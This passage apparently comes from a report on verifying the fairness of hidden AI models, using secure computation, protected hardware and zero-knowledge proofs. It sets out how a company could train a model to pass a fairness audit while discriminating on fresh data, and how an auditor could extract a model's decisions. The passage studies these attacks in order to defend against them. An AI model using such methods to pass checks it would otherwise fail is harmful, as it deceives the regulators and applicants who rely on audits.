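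Pentyala and colleagues tested a credit-scoring model with 47 parameters on 200 people and an image model with 1.48 million parameters on 56 pictures of faces. The times below are for computing selection rates in the credit test and error rates in the image test.

| Model | Who does the calculation | Everyone follows the protocol | Protected against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Company and auditor | 3.3 seconds | 4 minutes |
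| | Three outside servers | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Image recognition | Company and auditor | 1.6 hours | 11.9 hours |
| | Three outside servers | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes |

Using three servers is much faster, but it assumes that no two of them work together, because any two could combine their shares and read everything. When the company and the auditor do the calculation themselves, neither has to trust anyone else. Pentyala and colleagues argue that an auditor can usually wait for this safer version, since an audit doesn't need an instant answer.

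Running the model takes nearly all the time. In the slowest test, classifying the 56 pictures took 42,516 seconds and computing the error rates took 229. Secure computation is therefore much more practical when the decisions already exist. An employer could supply its past decisions and another organisation could supply the applicants' race. They could then compute selection rates for a model of any size without running it.

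Progress on large models has been slower. Pentyala and colleagues expect running time to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. By that crude estimate, a model with eight billion parameters would take about 48 minutes per input in the fastest version and 47 days in the slowest. Bicakci judged in April 2026 that secure multiparty computation was still impractical for large language models, as was homomorphic encryption, a related method of calculating with encrypted data. Bicakci suggests running the language model in protected hardware and using cryptography only for smaller tasks, such as combining scores.

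### False inputs and small groups

Secure computation guarantees that the parties calculated correctly with the data they supplied, but a company can supply the wrong model or false records. Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel (2023), in *Verifiable Fairness*, designed a system that lets anyone check a fairness calculation from encrypted records on a public website. They still had to assume that the company reported its data and predictions honestly.

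*Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) addresses the risk that a company will swap its model for another after an audit. A regulator tests the hidden model through secure computation and signs a certificate containing the model's hash. When a customer later applies, the customer and the company compute the decision securely, and the customer accepts it only if the model matches the certificate. This protects customers even if the company breaks the rules in any way, but it assumes that the regulator follows them. It also requires a slow secure computation for every decision.

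An auditor could also misuse the method. If a test set contained only one woman, the selection rate for women would be 0% or 100%, which would reveal the model's decision about her. By repeating this with different women, the auditor would gain ordinary black-box access and could copy a simple model. The company can prevent this by setting a minimum group size and limiting the number of audits.

### Which questions can each method answer?

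| Question | Supervised access | Protected hardware | Secure multiparty computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a gap in outcomes? | Yes, if the company provides the records or lets the auditor run tests | Yes, including for language models of moderate size | Yes, for small models or for decisions that already exist |
| Did something inside the model cause it? | Often, if the auditor can analyse activations and change them | Possibly, if the auditor writes the analysis in advance | Rarely, and too slowly for large models |
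| Is there a fault in the training data? | Yes, if the auditor can read the data and question staff | Only a fault that a prepared program can detect | Only a fault that shows up in agreed calculations, such as counts by group |

The entries for protected hardware in the last two rows describe what it could do, since Schnabl and colleagues measured only a model's answers. A program in the protected area could also examine activations or training records, but its author would need to know what to look for.

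If an auditor only needs to count outcomes, the company has a good case for using one of the technical methods, but searching for a cause is less predictable. A program written in advance could have counted the young people in Rotterdam's training data, but only if its author had already suspected there were too few. No such count would have revealed that the hospital algorithm had the wrong target.

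## Can a company prove that a hidden model is fair?

The résumé firm could also test its own model and publish the result. Clients would normally have to trust the firm's report, but a zero-knowledge proof lets them check that a statement about the hidden weights is true without learning anything else about the weights. Unlike a test in protected hardware, the proof doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker.

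### How the scheme works

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the usual scheme:

1. The firm publishes a commitment, a short string that it calculates from the weights and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the firm can't find different weights that match it.
2. The firm proves that the committed model meets a fairness threshold, such as a gap in selection rates of at most two percentage points on a particular test set.
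3. Each time the model judges an applicant, the firm sends the decision with a proof that the committed model made it.

The random number protects small models. The logistic regression that a rival copied with three queries has only three constants, −3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the firm calculated the string from these alone, a rival could try all of the roughly eight million combinations of constants between −10 and 10 with one decimal place and see which one produced the same string.

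As long as clients check the proofs in the third step, the firm can't pass the audit with one model and use another afterwards. But the commitment has to cover everything that affects decisions. If the firm commits only to the weights, an employer can still change the cutoff or the system prompt.

A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. Completeness means that if the statement is true and the firm follows the procedure, the checker will accept the proof. Soundness means that if the statement is false, a dishonest firm has practically no chance of producing a proof that the checker accepts. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns only that the statement is true. Soundness covers only the exact statement proved, so a proof about 1,000 test résumés does not guarantee anything about how the model will treat the next applicant.

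Many proof systems spare the checker from repeating the whole calculation by turning it into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials can agree at no more points than the higher of their degrees. For example, $x^2$ and $3x - 2$ are equal only at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The firm first commits to its polynomials, and the checker then picks a random point and compares their values there. With $10^{38}$ possible points, a false equation has almost no chance of holding at the one chosen, even if the polynomials have degrees in the millions. Random masks hide what the values would otherwise reveal about the model's weights.

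### Do similar applicants get the same decision?

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, designed a certificate for each individual decision. They used a definition called local individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. If $f$ is the model's decision and $x^*$ is the applicant, the certificate is a distance $\varepsilon$ such that

$$f(x) = f(x^*) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } d(x, x^*) \le \varepsilon$$

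The distance $d$ ignores protected attributes. Two applicants who differ only in sex are therefore at distance zero and must get the same decision.

Suppose the résumé model lowers a woman's log-odds by 0.5 and selects anyone whose log-odds are above zero. An applicant with four years' experience and a test mark of six gets 1.6 as a man and 1.1 as a woman, so the model selects both. Dividing each figure by the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.64$, gives a distance to the cutoff of 2.5 for a man and 1.7 for a woman. The certificate is the smaller distance, 1.7, and the model will also select anyone of either sex whose experience and mark lie within that distance of this applicant's. An applicant with two years' experience and a mark of five gets 0.3 as a man and −0.2 as a woman. The decision then depends on sex, so no certificate is possible.

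The type of neural network that Yadav and colleagues studied divides all possible applicants into regions and applies a different linear formula in each, so it has no single straight cutoff. Their algorithm starts in the applicant's region and searches outwards until it reaches a place where the decision changes. It reports a distance that may be too short but is never too long, because proving the exact distance would take much more computation.

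On a German credit dataset, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and was 43.5 kilobytes. The networks were tiny, and one had only 130 parameters.

A low certificate doesn't necessarily mean the model is biased. If a model ignores sex completely, $\varepsilon$ is the applicant's distance from the cutoff, so anyone who barely passes gets a low figure. A high certificate can also be misleading. A model that lowers scores for career breaks treats a man and a woman with the same break alike, so it could give both a high certificate while selecting far fewer women overall.

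### A fairness score from the weights alone

A company can prove a gap between groups by running the hidden model on many test cases and proving each result, but this is slow. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OATH, an earlier scheme that reduced the number of cases from a million to 7,600, would still need 343,000 seconds, about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters. *FairZK* also presents a method that avoids running the model.

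They calculate an upper limit on the gap from the weights and a few statistics about the population. For logistic regression, it is

$$\text{gap} \le 0.25\,\Big|\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\Big| + 0.5\sum_i |w_i|\,\Delta_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$, $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two groups' averages for that feature, and $\Delta_i$ is the furthest that anyone lies from their own group's average. The 0.25 is the steepest slope of the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities.

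Suppose the résumé model ignores sex, and men average one more year of experience than women but have the same average test mark. No applicant is more than five years or four marks from their group's average. The first part of the limit is 0.25 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.1, and the second is 0.5 × (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 4) = 2. The proof would show only that the gap is at most 2.1, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1.

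Zhang and colleagues had the same problem. For neural networks, their method repeats the calculation at every layer, assuming each layer stretches the difference between groups as much as it could, so the overestimates build up. They therefore treat the result as a score for comparing models of the same design. The table shows three neural networks for each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Actual gaps, in percentage points | Proven scores |
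|---|---|---|
| Income | 13.8, 9.5 and 0.7 | 98, 57 and 55 |
| German credit | 8.7, 4.9 and 1.4 | 2,022, 1,590 and 301 |
| COMPAS | 24.9, 16.1 and 0.0 | 173, 65 and 10 |

Within each dataset, a smaller gap comes with a lower score. But the fairest German credit model has a higher score than the least fair COMPAS model, and two of the income models have almost the same score although their gaps are 9.5 and 0.7 points. A regulator could hardly use these scores to set a threshold. Zhang and colleagues suggest publishing reference scores for each design, which would help with the mismatch between German credit and COMPAS but not with the similar scores of the two income models.

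The limit also applies to average scores, not to decisions. If every man scored 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but a cutoff of 0.50 would select all the men and none of the women.

The method's main advantage is speed. Zhang and colleagues proved the score of a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on a laptop. Proving the score of a logistic regression model on the income data took three milliseconds, while proving the model's output for everyone in the dataset took 5.4 seconds. The method needs no individual records if public statistics describe the population well enough. But census figures describe everyone in a region, and the people who apply for a particular job may be very different.

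### Robustness and language models

Two systems from 2026 handle far larger models than FairProof but prove less direct forms of fairness. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) mainly prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input leave the decision unchanged. This is close to individual fairness, but a fairness proof must also cover every value of the protected attribute.

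*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairness check for language models that compares a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on data from two groups. The check doesn't suit hiring decisions, because a model could predict men's and women's résumés equally well and still recommend fewer women.

| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
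| FairProof | Similar people get the same decision | About 130 parameters | 1.17 minutes per person on credit data |
| OATH | Gap between groups on test cases | 62,000 | About four days (estimated) |
| FairZK | A score related to the gap | 47 million | 5.7 minutes |
| Zhong and colleagues' system | Small changes don't alter the decision | 2.9 million | 5 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A value such as the difference in loss | 13 billion | 2.2 minutes for the operations covered |

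The times aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. It takes ten seconds with Zhong and colleagues' system and under half a second with zkLLMPoT.

These figures, except FairProof's, also leave out the proofs for individual decisions after the audit. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove one output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving decisions about 2,000 applicants would take almost three weeks on one machine. An employer could ask for proofs of only a random sample, as long as the firm had to commit to all its decisions before learning which ones the employer would check.

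### An honestly trained model can still cheat

A client might also want proof that the company trained its model properly. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The company commits to both the training data and the model, then proves that the standard training procedure produces that model from that data.

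Melissaris and colleagues also show how a small oversight can undermine soundness. Proof systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed number. If it wrapped round at 1,000, then 3 − 5 would give 998, and a company might pass off a negative result as a large positive one. The researchers found weaknesses of this kind in earlier proofs and added checks that keep every number within its permitted range.

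Even a flawless proof of training doesn't show that the company chose its training data honestly. Luck and colleagues exploited this in an attack. If a company knows the test cases before it commits to a model, it can prepare training data that teach the model to treat those cases fairly and other people differently. It then trains the model by the approved method, so every proof is correct and the model passes the test.

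In one attack, a model was over 99% accurate in the audit but less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same population. Other attacks targeted fairness tests, using decision trees on three public datasets. The gap between the rates of favourable decisions for men and women was close to zero in the audit and close to 1 on fresh data, which means the model favoured nearly everyone of one sex and almost nobody of the other.

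The attack was weaker on neural networks. On US employment data, the networks averaged 89% accuracy in the audit and 70% on fresh data. Luck and colleagues also tried two standard statistical tests that compare the averages and spread of the training data with those of the audit data. Neither detected the manipulation.

A real company would have more use for a mild version that hid a gap of, say, ten points.

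Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for proving accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable as designed. The other three don't specify when the company sees the test data, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which would expose them to the attack. Of the four schemes that deal with fairness, the vulnerable ones rely on data that the company supplies. FairProof and OATH are more resistant because they check decisions about real customers, but this means FairProof can't guarantee anything before the model is in use. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography isn't broken. The proofs establish what their designers claimed about a particular dataset, but an auditor needs to know more than that.

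### Why the test data must come last

The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test cases. The auditor then draws fresh cases at random from the relevant population, and the company proves how the committed model performs on them. This order prevents the company from tailoring the model to the test.

With this order, the auditor can draw a conclusion about the whole population. Suppose the auditor tolerates a true gap of $t$ and allows for a sampling error of $\delta$ in each group's selection rate. The model passes if its measured gap is at most $t + 2\delta$. Luck and colleagues proved that

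$$P(\text{pass, if the true gap exceeds } t + 4\delta) \le 4e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of test cases from the smaller group. The same formula limits the chance that a model with a true gap of $t$ or less fails.

If $t$ and $\delta$ are both two percentage points, a model passes with a measured gap of up to six points. With about 10,400 test cases per group, a model with a true gap above ten points has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. Reducing $\delta$ to one point would lower this ten-point threshold to six, but would require about 41,500 cases per group. These sample sizes are large partly because the formula holds for any selection rates.

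The proofs take longer as the number of cases grows. The estimated time for OATH is about 45 seconds per case, so 83,000 cases would take around six weeks, even for a network with only 62,000 parameters.

A public dataset can't protect against a company that studied it before committing to a model. A private test set usually works only once, because the company sees the cases during the audit. If the company later updates its model, it needs a new commitment and the auditor needs new data. The auditor should also count failed attempts, because a company with a biased model and a 0.1% chance of passing each audit could have almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of 100.

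Fresh cases are expensive to collect, and the company sees the applicants' records in this procedure, even though the proof hides the model's weights from the auditor. Luck and colleagues suggest secure multiparty computation as one way to hide these records, which would add to the cost. Another option is to keep auditing decisions about real users after deployment.

### Checking fewer cases

Judging the results can cost more than collecting the cases. To compare error rates, for example, an auditor might need experienced recruiters to decide which applicants are qualified. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) studied how a company could do most of this work without the auditor having to trust the company.

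A simple version uses spot checks. Suppose the auditor collects 10,000 new applications from one group after the firm has fixed its model. The firm's recruiters judge all of them and send the auditor every result. The auditor's own recruiters then recheck 150 at random instead of judging all 10,000. To shift an error rate measured over the whole sample by two percentage points, the firm would have to falsify at least 200 results. If 200 are false, the chance that the recheck misses all of them is $0.98^{150}$, or about 5%.

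To detect a discrepancy of size $g$, the auditor generally needs to evaluate only about $1/g$ cases instead of $1/g^2$, but still needs to collect about $1/g^2$. Couteau and colleagues proved that no amount of interaction with the company can reduce the number of cases collected when the true rate isn't close to 0% or 100%. They also explain how to apply the method to several measures, including accuracy and group fairness.

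The auditor runs the model on the cases chosen for checking, so the method isn't a zero-knowledge proof. It suits a firm that will allow black-box access but not one that wants to hide every output.

The method also depends on the two sides judging cases in nearly the same way. Couteau and colleagues allow for honest disagreement by subtracting twice its average size from $g$. If the recruiters disagree about 1% of applications, an auditor looking for a two-point discrepancy has no margin left. The method would therefore struggle with cultural bias, where reviewers often disagree about what counts as a good answer.

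Synthetic data can also reduce the number of cases. If both sides use the same generator and a random number that neither controls, such as a lottery result, the auditor has to generate only about $1/g$ cases. But the result describes how the model treats invented applicants, and the generator may have its own biases.

### The right measure and the right people

Someone still has to decide what the company should prove. A useful model often can't have both equal selection rates and equal error rates, so a firm could honestly prove whichever one its model satisfies. The maker of the hospital algorithm might have given a sound proof that it predicted costs accurately for Black and White patients, although cost was the wrong thing to predict.

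The choice of test data is just as important. A zero-knowledge proof could have shown the Northeastern auditors that pymetrics calculated the impact ratio correctly on its pool of past players, without revealing any code. But the proof, like their audit, would have missed the adverse impact that the Stanford researchers found among real applicants.

Cryptography can't correct errors in the data being audited. If the auditor guesses applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, a valid proof may show a four-point gap between racial groups when the true gap is nine points.
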